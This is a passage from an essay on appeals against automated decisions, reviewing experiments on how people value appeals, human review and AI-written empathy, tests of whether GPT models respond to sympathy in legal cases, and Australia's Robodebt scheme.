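| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to +0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The choice of 0.05 as the bound is a matter of judgment, but the interval for the appeal would also fit within a bound of 0.03. The top of the interval is far below the predicted 0.14. By the same arithmetic, an increase of 0.022 would mean that appeals corrected only about 8% of wrongful rejections. An appeal that rarely works should be worth about 0.01 when the error rate is 10%, but participants valued the appeal at 0.150.

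Human involvement failed the test, but its value was lowest when errors were most common, which is the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts. It was worth 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. People who wanted a human to catch mistakes should have valued one most at the 30% rate.

Whether human involvement lost value as errors rose depends on how one measures it. When the error rate was 10%, involving a human raised the probability that a system would be chosen from about 45% to 74%. When it was 30%, the probability rose from about 20% to 44%. The second increase is smaller in percentage points, but in both cases human involvement slightly more than tripled the odds. In a statistical model based on odds, the change is not significant, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that human involvement loses value as errors rise.

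Another comparison goes against the error-correction account. Participants liked a human who decided after AI suggestions slightly better than one who decided after AI screening, by 0.030. Only the first arrangement lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject, so the gap should have widened as the AI's wrongful rejections increased, but it hardly changed.

### What else could explain a constant value

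Wang and colleagues mention two reasons why people who care about errors might still value an appeal equally at every error rate. People may suspect that an employer whose system makes many mistakes will also handle appeals badly, which could offset the greater need for correction. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The descriptions covered whether an appeal was available but not how often appeals succeeded.

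A simpler possibility is that participants counted advantages. To predict how many wrongful rejections an appeal would reverse, they had to multiply two numbers, one of which the researchers did not give. Judging from their average pay, participants spent about five minutes on the whole study, in which they made eight choices among systems with six features each and rated how acceptable every system was. Someone in a hurry might treat "available" as a point in a system's favour regardless of its other features. The appeal would then have the same value at every error rate, whether the participant wanted it for respect, influence or accuracy.

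The results for the opt-out give some reason for this worry. Participants valued the chance to ask for a human evaluation equally whether AI would otherwise decide alone or a human was already going to decide. It should surely be worth less when a human is already deciding, although it may still let an applicant avoid the AI screen or the AI's suggestions. Participants even valued the appeal slightly more when a human was involved from the start, but that difference disappears in the model that uses odds.

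Counting advantages can't fully explain participants' choices, because they gave the features very different weights. They valued a human four times as much as an audit. They also responded steadily to the error rate, and 92% noticed afterwards that it had varied. Leaving out the fastest participants and those who answered mechanically barely changed the average effects. People may still have known what they wanted but not worked out how one feature should change the value of another.

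The result is fairly strong evidence against the view that job seekers want appeals in proportion to the errors they expect appeals to fix. It doesn't distinguish between the control account and the standing account, since both predict little change. Both also predict the low value of the bias audit, because an audit neither lets an applicant influence the decision nor gives anyone a reason to listen to her.

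The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort, whereas real appellants have to find documents, write letters and wait. An appeal may matter more to tenants than it did to these participants, because a job seeker can apply elsewhere but a tenant has only one council. Real applicants may also put up with procedures they dislike. On average, participants' willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring was higher than their agreement that such employers have the right to decide this way.

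### Who reviews, how, and how fast

Wang and colleagues always offered an appeal to a human, so their results can't show whether people would have wanted an appeal to software. *What's the Appeal?* (2022), another conjoint experiment, run a few years earlier by a research group led by Henrietta Lyons, varied who reviewed a decision, how the review worked, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to who reviewed it.

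Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, where having a human mattered more than any other procedural feature. The human in the hiring experiment made the original decision, and people may care more about who makes a decision than about who checks it. The hiring experiment also left out speed, so applicants would not have considered how long a human might take. A borrower who has to wait two months for a considerate human may prefer a program that answers tonight.

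Participation is part of how a review treats someone, so its importance is a reason to look beyond whether a human or a machine does the review. But people can want to participate for any of the reasons interviewees gave when they commented on what makes a review fair: the likelihood of a favourable result, a full and accurate understanding of their situation, human involvement, and dignity.

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) tested the control account more directly. They proposed that people want control over the process to improve their chances, and that humans seem easier to influence than algorithms. In an online study, people who generally like to be in control were especially keen on human reviewers, as this explanation would predict. Participants also considered interaction with the reviewer important,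 because it allows influence and ensures understanding.

This is the most direct support for the control account among the studies of appeals, but researchers can't randomly assign people to want control over their lives. Those who want it may differ from others in many ways, such as distrusting technology or having more confidence in their ability to argue. The desire to control one's life is also broader than the desire to sway a reviewer. A woman who hates the thought of a program running her life may want a human reviewer out of self-respect, even if she expects the same refusal. Wanting "understanding" is not clearly a desire for control either, since a tenant may only want the official to understand that the payroll entry is wrong.

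A better test would separate whether the reviewer is human from whether people can influence the decision. Researchers could describe an official who must apply the rule strictly and a program that can make exceptions for hardship. If people prefer human reviewers because humans are easier to sway, many should switch to the program. Those who still choose the official would have another reason.

### Kim's loan

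*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared having an appeal with having none, and tested the appeal separately from human oversight of the original decision. The 267 participants read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected within a few hours. Kim wanted the loan for a house in some versions and for a holiday in others. The versions also varied in whether the bank explained the decision, and whether it used software alone or had an employee check cases in which the software was not confident.

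The bank handled objections in one of three ways. It allowed no appeal, citing a lack of time; it let Kim object and supply new information for the same system to assess; or it let Kim ask for a new decision, based on the original information, from a human who had not been involved before. The last two options came from a preliminary study of 58 people. About half of them wanted to contest the factors behind a decision or their weights, and ten wanted to contest the use of AI.

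One kind of appeal gives Kim a voice but keeps the same decision-maker. The other brings in a new decision-maker but doesn't let Kim say anything new. Appeals usually combine a voice with a new decision-maker. Both kinds raised ratings of procedural fairness by about the same amount. Explanations raised ratings of the information Kim received. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. In a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did.

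The failure of oversight is hard to explain on the error-correction account. The employee was there to catch the software's mistakes and reviewed the cases where they were most likely. People who valued human involvement for this purpose should have found the process fairer. If anything, they found it slightly less consistent and more biased. The result is easier to explain on the control and standing accounts, since Kim never meets the employee and can't influence them.

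The effect of the appeals favours error correction somewhat more, although it is smaller than it looks. Procedural fairness was the average of seven ratings, and the rating of whether Kim could get a decision corrected changed by far the most. A process with an appeal almost has to score higher on that rating, so this part of the result mainly shows that participants had noticed the appeal.

Ratings of voice and influence are more interesting. Participants gave them on a scale from −3 to +3.

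| | No appeal | New information, same system | Same information, new human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, participants tended to deny that Kim had a voice or any influence. They credited Kim with about as much voice when a human would look again at the old file as when Kim could add something to it, and the small difference could be due to chance. If voice meant only the opportunity to supply facts, the appeal that let Kim add to the file should have scored much higher. Perhaps people feel that a person has some voice as soon as another person attends to the case, which would fit the standing account. Or perhaps they assumed that Kim could explain things to the reviewer, although the description did not include this.

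Participants also thought the process more ethical when the appeal went to a human than when it went back to the same system. Having an employee oversee the original decision did not have the same effect. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people want a human involved in the review even if one was involved earlier. They had not planned this analysis, and they tested many ratings, so a difference like this could easily arise by chance.

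In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not the bank already had an employee checking cases. Some wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone at the bank. But 47 pointed out that leaving humans out could make the process quicker.

Wang and colleagues suggest why a human mattered so much to their job seekers and so little in Kim's case. Their participants had to choose between systems, and the human made the decision instead of supervising it. The job seekers were also choosing for themselves, while Kim was a stranger. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant because people tend to call a process unfair when it goes against them.

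The experiment measured informational and procedural justice but not interpersonal justice. The bank was neither polite nor rude to Kim in any version, so the results show what an appeal adds to a procedure, but not whether a respectful reviewer would add anything further.

### Appeals to Facebook

An appeal that looks good in a description may disappoint people who use it. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing unfavourable decisions about social media content with having no appeal. None of the designs made people find the decisions fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

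The result seems to contradict Yurrita and colleagues, but the two experiments gave people different tasks. Kim's judges read that an appeal existed, while the social media users wrote appeals, which may remind people how little they know about who will read them. Users also have years of experience with a platform, as the title suggests, whereas Kim's bank had no history.

Like some of the holiday-rental hosts, these users objected in writing to the system as well as to their own result. They contested the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, much of which an appeal form can miss. A reviewer who restores a deleted post resolves only the complaint about the decision. Someone who thinks the company shouldn't police the conversation, or that it punishes one user for what it lets another do, may still feel wronged after getting the post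 back.

This result is roughly what we would expect under the control account, since people didn't feel more in control and so had no reason to find the process fairer. It is harder to explain under the standing account, because the chance to state their case didn't help at all. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment on voice, students valued speaking to the experimenter even when it was too late to change anything. But they spoke to someone who had set the task and was there to hear them. A text box on a platform doesn't give people any sign that somebody is listening, which is what matters under the standing account.

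*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, describes workshops in which users designed their own ways of contesting decisions. "Designing with compassion" was among the ideas that emerged. The paper begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required people to use their real names. The company's refusal to believe his surname was both a mistake and an insult. A bare notice of reinstatement would correct the mistake but might not repair the insult. His wish for a human reviewer would be consistent with wanting respect, influence and fewer errors all at once, so workshops can show that people think of compassion but can't isolate its effect.

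### An experiment that varies the reviewer's conduct

The experiments described here varied whether an appeal existed, who reviewed it, whether people could participate, or how good the software was. None varied how kindly the reviewer behaved. The closest is the holiday-rental experiment by Yurrita et al. (2025), in which participants only rated the decision-maker's goodwill. An experiment on kindness would need real reviews with something at stake, and would have to keep participants from mistaking kindness for leniency.

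Suppose that researchers pay people to copy out the details of 20 receipts. Software checks the work, rejects part of it and withholds some of the pay. For half the participants, the software is wrong and they can see that their copy matches the receipt. The others really did make mistakes. All of them can write to a human reviewer, who answers each message in one of three ways:

- **Curt.** The reviewer acknowledges the message in one line and gives the rule.
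- **Respectful.** The reviewer uses the participant's name, responds to each point and gives the same rule with the same reasons.
- **Compassionate.** The reviewer does all this and also responds to any hardship the participant mentions, by releasing the undisputed part of the pay today instead of on Friday.

The researchers also vary the reviewer's power. Half the participants learn that the reviewer can restore their pay. The other half learn that the amount is final and that the reviewer can only hear them out and deal with the timing. The first group also learns that all reviewers restore pay equally often, say in three cases out of ten. Everyone rates the review before learning the result, so the result can't affect their rating. To show whether they value good treatment enough to pay for it, participants then choose a reviewer for a second task and have to give up a little of their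 pay if they want the respectful or compassionate one.

The accounts make different predictions. If people want to know that they count, they should prefer the respectful reviewer to the curt one by about the same amount whether or not the reviewer can change the result. If they want influence, they should prefer the respectful reviewer mainly when the result can change, and not if they believe all reviewers restore pay equally often. If they want errors corrected, people whose work was right should value the appeal much more than people who made mistakes, and neither group should care much about the reviewer's manner. Comparing the respectful reviewer with the compassionate one would show what concern adds to courtesy, though some participants might prefer the compassionate reviewer only because they get their money early. To check this, a further group could get early payment from a curt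 reviewer.

Such a study would have to be large. It would need about 780 people in the curt and respectful reviewer groups together to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between them (*d* = 0.2). Testing whether that difference depends on the reviewer's power would take more people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If the two differences were also 0.2 apart, the study would need about 3,100 people, more than in the hiring experiment and over ten times as many as judged Kim's loan. The researchers would also owe everyone the withheld pay and an explanation at the end.

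Losing a few dollars in an experiment is much less serious than losing the rent money, so a council could learn more by studying real appeals. Officials would review every case under the same rules, then choose at random whether to send the standard letter or a more considerate one with the same decision and reasons, so the choice of letter wouldn't affect anyone's entitlement. The council could then ask tenants how it had treated them, and compare the answers of those who lost with the answers of those who won.

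## Experiments on whether a machine can show compassion

A language model could write considerate letters to tenants at almost no cost and answer their replies at any hour. Whether it could replace a human reviewer depends on what people mean by compassion. A tenant might want words that sound caring, or somebody who actually cares. She might also want a decision that gives weight to her hardship, such as one that lets her repay in instalments. She can get one of these without the others. For example, the council could send her a warm letter that nobody meant and still not pay her rent, or it could resume the payments and tell her in two lines of standard text.

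Researchers have tested the effects of caring words, and of believing that someone cares, mostly in conversations where a person describes a personal trouble, such as a bereavement or a breakup, and gets a comforting reply. Hardly any of the evidence comes from appeals. A person offering comfort usually has no power over the other's income and doesn't have to refuse a request. The results are therefore a better guide to how people react to a machine's sympathy in general than to how a tenant would react to sympathy from a program that had just turned her down.

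### Caring words and the AI label

People may react to the wording of a reply or to what they believe about its author. To separate these effects, researchers show people replies written by humans and by AI, and mislabel the author of some replies.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from a person or from AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants in Yin's study who got correctly labelled replies felt equally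 heard by the person and the AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether the label on a reply alone changes how people respond to it. In nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. Participants found the replies labeled as human more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student's plan for repeating one of the studies, puts the original effect at *d* = 0.34. At that size, a random reader of a reply labeled as human would rate it higher than a random reader of one labeled as AI would about 60% of the time.

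The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A plausible reason is that a program can prove it has understood a problem by describing it accurately, but has no similar way to prove that it cares. A tenant might accept an automated letter's correct explanation of the mix-up over her wages and still be irritated by its claim to be sorry.

Rubin and colleagues also found that participants thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, varied whether medical advice was labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with AI. In the first study, about 1,050 people found the advice more empathetic when the label named only a human than when it named only an AI (*d* = 0.27).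 They found it no more empathetic when the label named a human working with AI than when it named AI alone. An official who uses a chatbot to polish a sincere letter may therefore get little credit for sincerity if the tenant finds out.

These experiments varied who people thought was addressing them, while the comparison of human and AI wording is about how the reply treats them.

### A partial replication in 2026

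Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested both effects again with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written 50 of the texts and GPT-4 the other 50. Participants rated how well the author seemed to detect the friend's emotions, whether the author seemed to share them, and whether the author seemed motivated to engage with the friend empathetically. The last of these, which psychologists call motivational empathy, is the closest to compassion. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the average ratings of motivational empathy on a five-point scale were:

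| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.96 | 3.86 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

GPT-4's wording raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and the AI label lowered it by 0.1 to 0.2. Text correctly labelled as AI-written therefore still scored slightly higher (4.13) than text correctly labelled as human-written (3.96). GPT-4 also seemed better at detecting emotions (*d* = 0.50), but not at sharing them.

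Festor and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence of a bias against text labelled as AI. In the first experiment, none of the label's effects were significant at their strict threshold, which allowed a 1% chance of a false positive. But average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label on every measure, for both kinds of text. The manipulation was also weak, since 31% of the original participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the texts and were excluded.

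In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label now clearly reduced ratings of the advice's overall quality and of how far its author seemed to share the friend's emotions. The effect on motivational empathy narrowly missed significance at the 1% level. Together, the two experiments suggest that the label effect is real but small, and smaller than the benefit of GPT-4's wording. A typical automated letter might do worse than GPT-4's texts, which were unusually human-like. GPT-4 had written them under instructions to seem human, and Festor and colleagues chose the 50 that earlier readers had found most convincing.

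### Choosing a person anyway

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between empathy from a human and from an AI, with honest labels throughout. In three of the four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as going to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a reply from a "human" or an "AI" deck of cards. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, chose a human or an AI to respond to each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

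Participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they found the AI replies more empathetic and felt more heard when they read them. On a seven-point scale, the difference was over 0.8 points in the first two studies, partly because the human replies were weak. Five student research assistants had written 200 replies between them, which may have worn down their empathy. When the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other writers chosen for their empathy, the AI's advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. In the study of people's own situations, where a different stranger replied to each participant, the advantage was about 0.26 points.

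So whether people choose a human doesn't depend only on how good the reply feels. Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement, and Festor and colleagues report that they were willing to wait much longer for it. The rejected borrowers, by contrast, cared more about the speed of a review than about who conducted it. A loan applicant can use a quick answer from any source, but a grieving person who wants company may not consider a machine's quick answer to be company.

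Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have preferred humans because they dislike algorithms in general, not because of anything specific to empathy. The preference was also far from universal. In the study of real situations, about a quarter of participants chose AI for most of their situations, and another quarter chose humans and AI equally often. A council that offered only human sympathy would also disappoint some tenants.

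### Interviewed by an AI and then overruled

The people in these studies wanted comfort and got it, but nobody made a decision about them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an appeal, because every participant lost. About half of the 181 participants first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. The interviewer spoke aloud, asked follow-up questions and responded quickly, to make the exchange feel like a real conversation. Later, all participants voted on three policies, including a $30 minimum wage, and learned each time that the decision had gone against them.

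Among people who saw only the proposals and the results, those who had been interviewed felt more heard by 0.51 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.76). One of them said in a follow-up conversation, "I did feel heard... I really did". The difference gives some support to the standing account, since the researchers had fixed the results in advance and the interview could not have changed them. But participants didn't know that, and a note on the voting page told them that an AI model had generated the proposals from interviews. Some may have felt heard because they thought they had some influence. Another interviewee said that if a proposal went the right way, "they must have listened", but that after a loss "I wouldn't feel that I was heard".

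The interview made people feel heard but had no significant effect on their trust in the result. A display that let participants explore other people's views and listen to recordings of their experiences raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations. The display helped less if people had also done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have been more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. If so, a council that adds a sympathetic chatbot to its appeals process but refuses as many people as before could make some refusals harder to accept.

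The experiment compared an AI interview with no interview, so it shows that people can feel heard by a machine, but not whether a human interviewer would have done better. It also did not vary the interviewer's warmth or how human it sounded, so it cannot show whether the human-like voice mattered or whether talking about oneself for 45 minutes to any attentive listener would have been enough.

A German survey, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), used a case more like the tenant's. It gave 488 people a story about a landlord and a tenant whose dispute goes to court, where an AI tool mediates without a human judge. Participants most often mentioned the risk of errors, followed by the lack of a human element, including a lack of empathy. One wrote that AI "cannot fully grasp the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict". But some named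 emotional relief as a benefit, because the parties would avoid the pressure of appearing before a human judge. This supports Huq's suspicion that facing a powerful stranger can be worse for people than facing a machine. On average, participants leaned slightly towards thinking that the benefits outweighed the risks (3.28 on a five-point scale).

### Sympathy in GPT's judgments

For a tenant who has lost her rent money, the decision matters more than the tone of the letter announcing it. Two experiments have tested whether a language model decides differently when a person deserves sympathy.

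In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. A military commander was appealing against his conviction for aiding war crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. The commander was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the court and showed no remorse. The differences between the two defendants had no bearing on the legal question.

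The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o differed by 6 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The contrast was sharpest when the precedent supported convicting Horvat. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

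Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The commander's character still made no significant difference. In one opinion, GPT-4o wrote that Horvat's work for reconciliation was "notable" but did not make his wartime actions less serious. The decision also stayed the same when they told it to reason like a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider more than the formal rules. His character made a measurable difference only when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

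Posner and Saran also tested six other models, each at two levels of randomness, with mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, did not respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to it at both levels and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic man at one level. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed some cues because the longest documents had to be summarized for it. This is doubtful, since the personal details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

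In the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A woman had been badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would give the woman the full amount, or Kansas law, which would give her only $250,000. Details such as whether a person worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs made either the woman or the driver the more sympathetic party.

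This time sympathy affected neither the judges' decisions nor GPT-5's. GPT-5 gave the answer that the experiment's designers considered legally correct in all 200 runs, while 52% of the judges did. Telling GPT-5 to consider sympathy did not change its results, and none of the seven other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, showed an effect either. Neither paper reports results for any model newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran left GPT-5.2 out of the war crimes case because it could not take in all the documents at once.

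The judges may still have been trying to do justice to the injured woman. Kansas law was correct in 46% of their cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. Posner and Saran think some judges may have avoided the cap, whether or not she was likeable, because it would have deprived her of most of her compensation. That would be closer to compassion than favouring a likeable defendant, since the judges would be responding to her suffering and doing something about it. But the gap is only about nine judges, so chance may explain part of it. GPT-4o and two Llama models also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

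### Hardship that the rules recognise

The researchers deliberately made sympathy legally irrelevant in these experiments, so a model that ignored it was doing what the law required. They also varied how admirable the parties were, and one commander's nationality, rather than how badly a decision would hurt them. The experiments therefore don't show that people can temper the law with compassion in a way that machines can't. If the judges went easier on Horvat partly because he was a Croat, that was prejudice. A benefits official who responded to character in the same way would help a charming tenant and turn away a rude one who needed a home just as much.

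If the council wrote a hardship exception into its rules, a model that follows rules as strictly as GPT-5 did might apply it more reliably than an official would, including to rude tenants. But such a model may dismiss hardship that the rules don't mention, such as a parent's weeks on a hospital ward, as GPT-4o dismissed Horvat's remorse. The council could tell the model to look for such cases. GPT-4o resisted a similar instruction, which is a reason to test this first, although that instruction conflicted with the law it was supposed to apply.

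A direct test would use pairs of files that are identical except that one mentions a hospital stay. Officials and models would decide the same files under three versions of the rules. The first would list hospital stays as grounds for leniency, the second would allow leniency for any serious hardship, and the third would leave no discretion. A model that was lenient only under the first version could apply compassion that people had already written into the rules, but could not extend it to new cases. Passing the test would not settle the separate dispute over whether mercy is fair.

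### Does care need someone who cares?

Some people would object that a model that makes all the right exceptions still shows no compassion. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people see AI as unable to feel, care or be emotionally invested, and that these are the qualities that make support effective. Wenger and colleagues describe a further objection. Empathy takes effort, so a person who makes that effort shows that the other person matters to them. A friend who sits up all night with the tenant loses sleep, while a chatbot loses nothing by talking to her and would have done the same for anyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* mentions physical presence and shared vulnerability as parts of empathy that may remain uniquely human.

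Wenger and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that support should be judged by what the recipient experiences. If she feels comforted and understood, the support has worked, whatever happened inside the person or machine that gave it. Human empathy is limited, and people often avoid giving it because it is tiring. A model doesn't get tired, and it is available to people who have nobody else to talk to.

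The data on effort don't settle whether machine empathy is worth less because it takes a model so little effort. Wenger and colleagues found that the more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more heard they felt, which fits that view. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by the text without considering how easily a model produces it, or they may have answered as if the AI were a person. A defender of machine empathy can say that people benefited anyway, though a critic can reply that they valued the replies partly for effort nobody had made.

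This dispute is mainly about comfort. An appeal is different because the reviewer acts for an institution, such as a council, which unlike a chatbot has something to give up. Suppose the council has set money aside to keep paying tenants' rent during appeals. It can then truthfully tell a tenant that it knows her rent is due on Friday and has already paid it. The council has spent money to help her, even if a program wrote every word of the letter. An official who pastes a standard sentence about "this difficult time" into a refusal shows no care, despite being human. If compassion means concern together with readiness to act, institutions can supply much of the action through software.

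Software can't give a tenant a person who has thought about her in particular. Some tenants won't miss this once the rent is paid. Others will, and the people who chose human replies even though they found the AI's replies better may have missed it too. They can recognize that a reply is better written and still want a person to have thought about them.

### Deception and disclosure

Wenger and colleagues cite critics who think that simulated empathy is deceptive, because the words express a feeling that doesn't exist. An organisation can answer this objection by telling people that they are dealing with AI. Wenger's participants always knew this and still felt more heard by the AI. Disclosure evidently doesn't remove the benefit, so an organisation can't justify hiding the AI by claiming that its sympathy would otherwise be useless.

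A council may still be tempted to hide its use of AI. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute concludes from Rubin's research that openness about AI could lower quality scores, and advises organisations to keep humans for sensitive cases. But secret use would also harm officials who write their own letters. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, published by the European Friends of the Hebrew University, reports that Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, expects that perceived sincerity may begin to disappear as people come to assume AI wrote every message. A tenant who has caught the council passing off an automated letter as personal has good reason to doubt the next one, even if an official wrote it.

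Telling people that an AI wrote a message corrects any false belief about who wrote it, but they may still have the impression that the writer cares. Festor and colleagues warn that people readily attribute human qualities to a model whose language resembles social interaction, and that knowing it is AI may not stop them. A human voice, a first name or a phrase such as "I was so sorry to read about your daughter" may strengthen this impression. A council can avoid falsely claiming that the program has feelings, and keep most of the courtesy, by having it acknowledge what the tenant wrote and tell her what will happen next.

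Appeals also allow a kind of deception that rarely arises when someone only wants comfort. A tenant who reads "I understand, and I'll do everything I can" may think her case is open and that the program can change the result. She may then wait for an answer instead of going to a lawyer, or admit to something the council later uses against her. Labeling the program "AI assistant" does not prevent this, because she also needs to know whether it can restore her rent, who will see what she tells it, and how to reach someone with the power to decide.

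## Cases: what people met when they appealed against systems in use

Participants in experiments read that software had turned them down, but they faced no lasting consequences. In Australia and the Netherlands, benefit agencies that relied partly on software demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Official inquiries later recorded how the agencies dealt with people who objected. These records are mostly evidence about how people were treated. They also have some bearing on who should decide, because many people who objected reached a human official, who often could not or would not help.

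### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

People on unemployment benefit in Australia report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid someone over a year or a whole job. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. If they didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, Centrelink assumed that the person had earned the tax office's total in equal fortnightly amounts.

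Take a woman who is out of work for the first half of a year and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job that pays $1,300 a fortnight and earns $16,900 over the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, that is $650. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight. The average implies that Centrelink overpaid her by

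(650 − 100) × 0.5 = $275

in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. It sends her a bill for $3,575, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is only sure to be right if people earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Before Robodebt, Centrelink's officers checked a mismatch by asking employers for pay records. The scheme passed this work to recipients, who had to find payslips that were several years old, sometimes from businesses that had closed. Without its officers doing these checks, Centrelink could open about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as it used to handle in a year.

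Centrelink told Deanna Amato, a former student, that she owed $2,754, and it took her tax refund. After she sued, the agency obtained her pay records and recalculated the debt as $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an average of her income could not, on its own, prove that she owed anything. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully demanded more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

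### Objecting to a robodebt

A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which made many people feel like criminals. Part of the cruelty was that people could hardly reach anyone. Centrelink wanted them to deal with the matter online, so its first letters left out the telephone number of the team responsible. Staff in local offices often sent visitors back to the website. Across all Centrelink's telephone lines, callers got an engaged tone about 55 million times in 2016–17.

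People who got through reached an officer who could do little to help. The officer could recalculate the debt if the person had payslips. If she had none, department policy let the average stand, however well she explained herself. Of the tenant's four options, this was at best the hearing without discretion, and the policy that restricted the officer was itself unlawful.

Some of the harshness came directly from people. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, warned on television that "we'll find you, we'll track you down". When recipients criticised the scheme in the press, his office gave journalists information about individual cases. The Royal Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using such information to discourage criticism. The department also passed debts to private collection firms and added a 10% fee to many debts where the person had not supplied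 the information it wanted.

Witnesses described fear, shame and months of worry. Some had paid because they assumed the government was right, or because they couldn't face arguing. Two mothers, Jennifer Miller and Kath Madgwick, told the Commission about their sons, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who had taken their own lives after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The Commission was confident these were not the only such deaths.

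Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the department was in effect taking money from people who did not owe it, but they did not stop the scheme. In the same year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for the people concerned and did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which would have published its reasons. So almost nobody outside the cases knew about the rulings, and the demands continued.

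Carney's rulings are good evidence for review by an independent person with legal knowledge and the power to cancel a debt. He corrected an error that the software could not have found, because the error was in the rule it applied. The rulings also support Huq's worry that individual reviews leave a faulty system running. They could have helped to correct the system if the department had been required to report each time the tribunal rejected its method.

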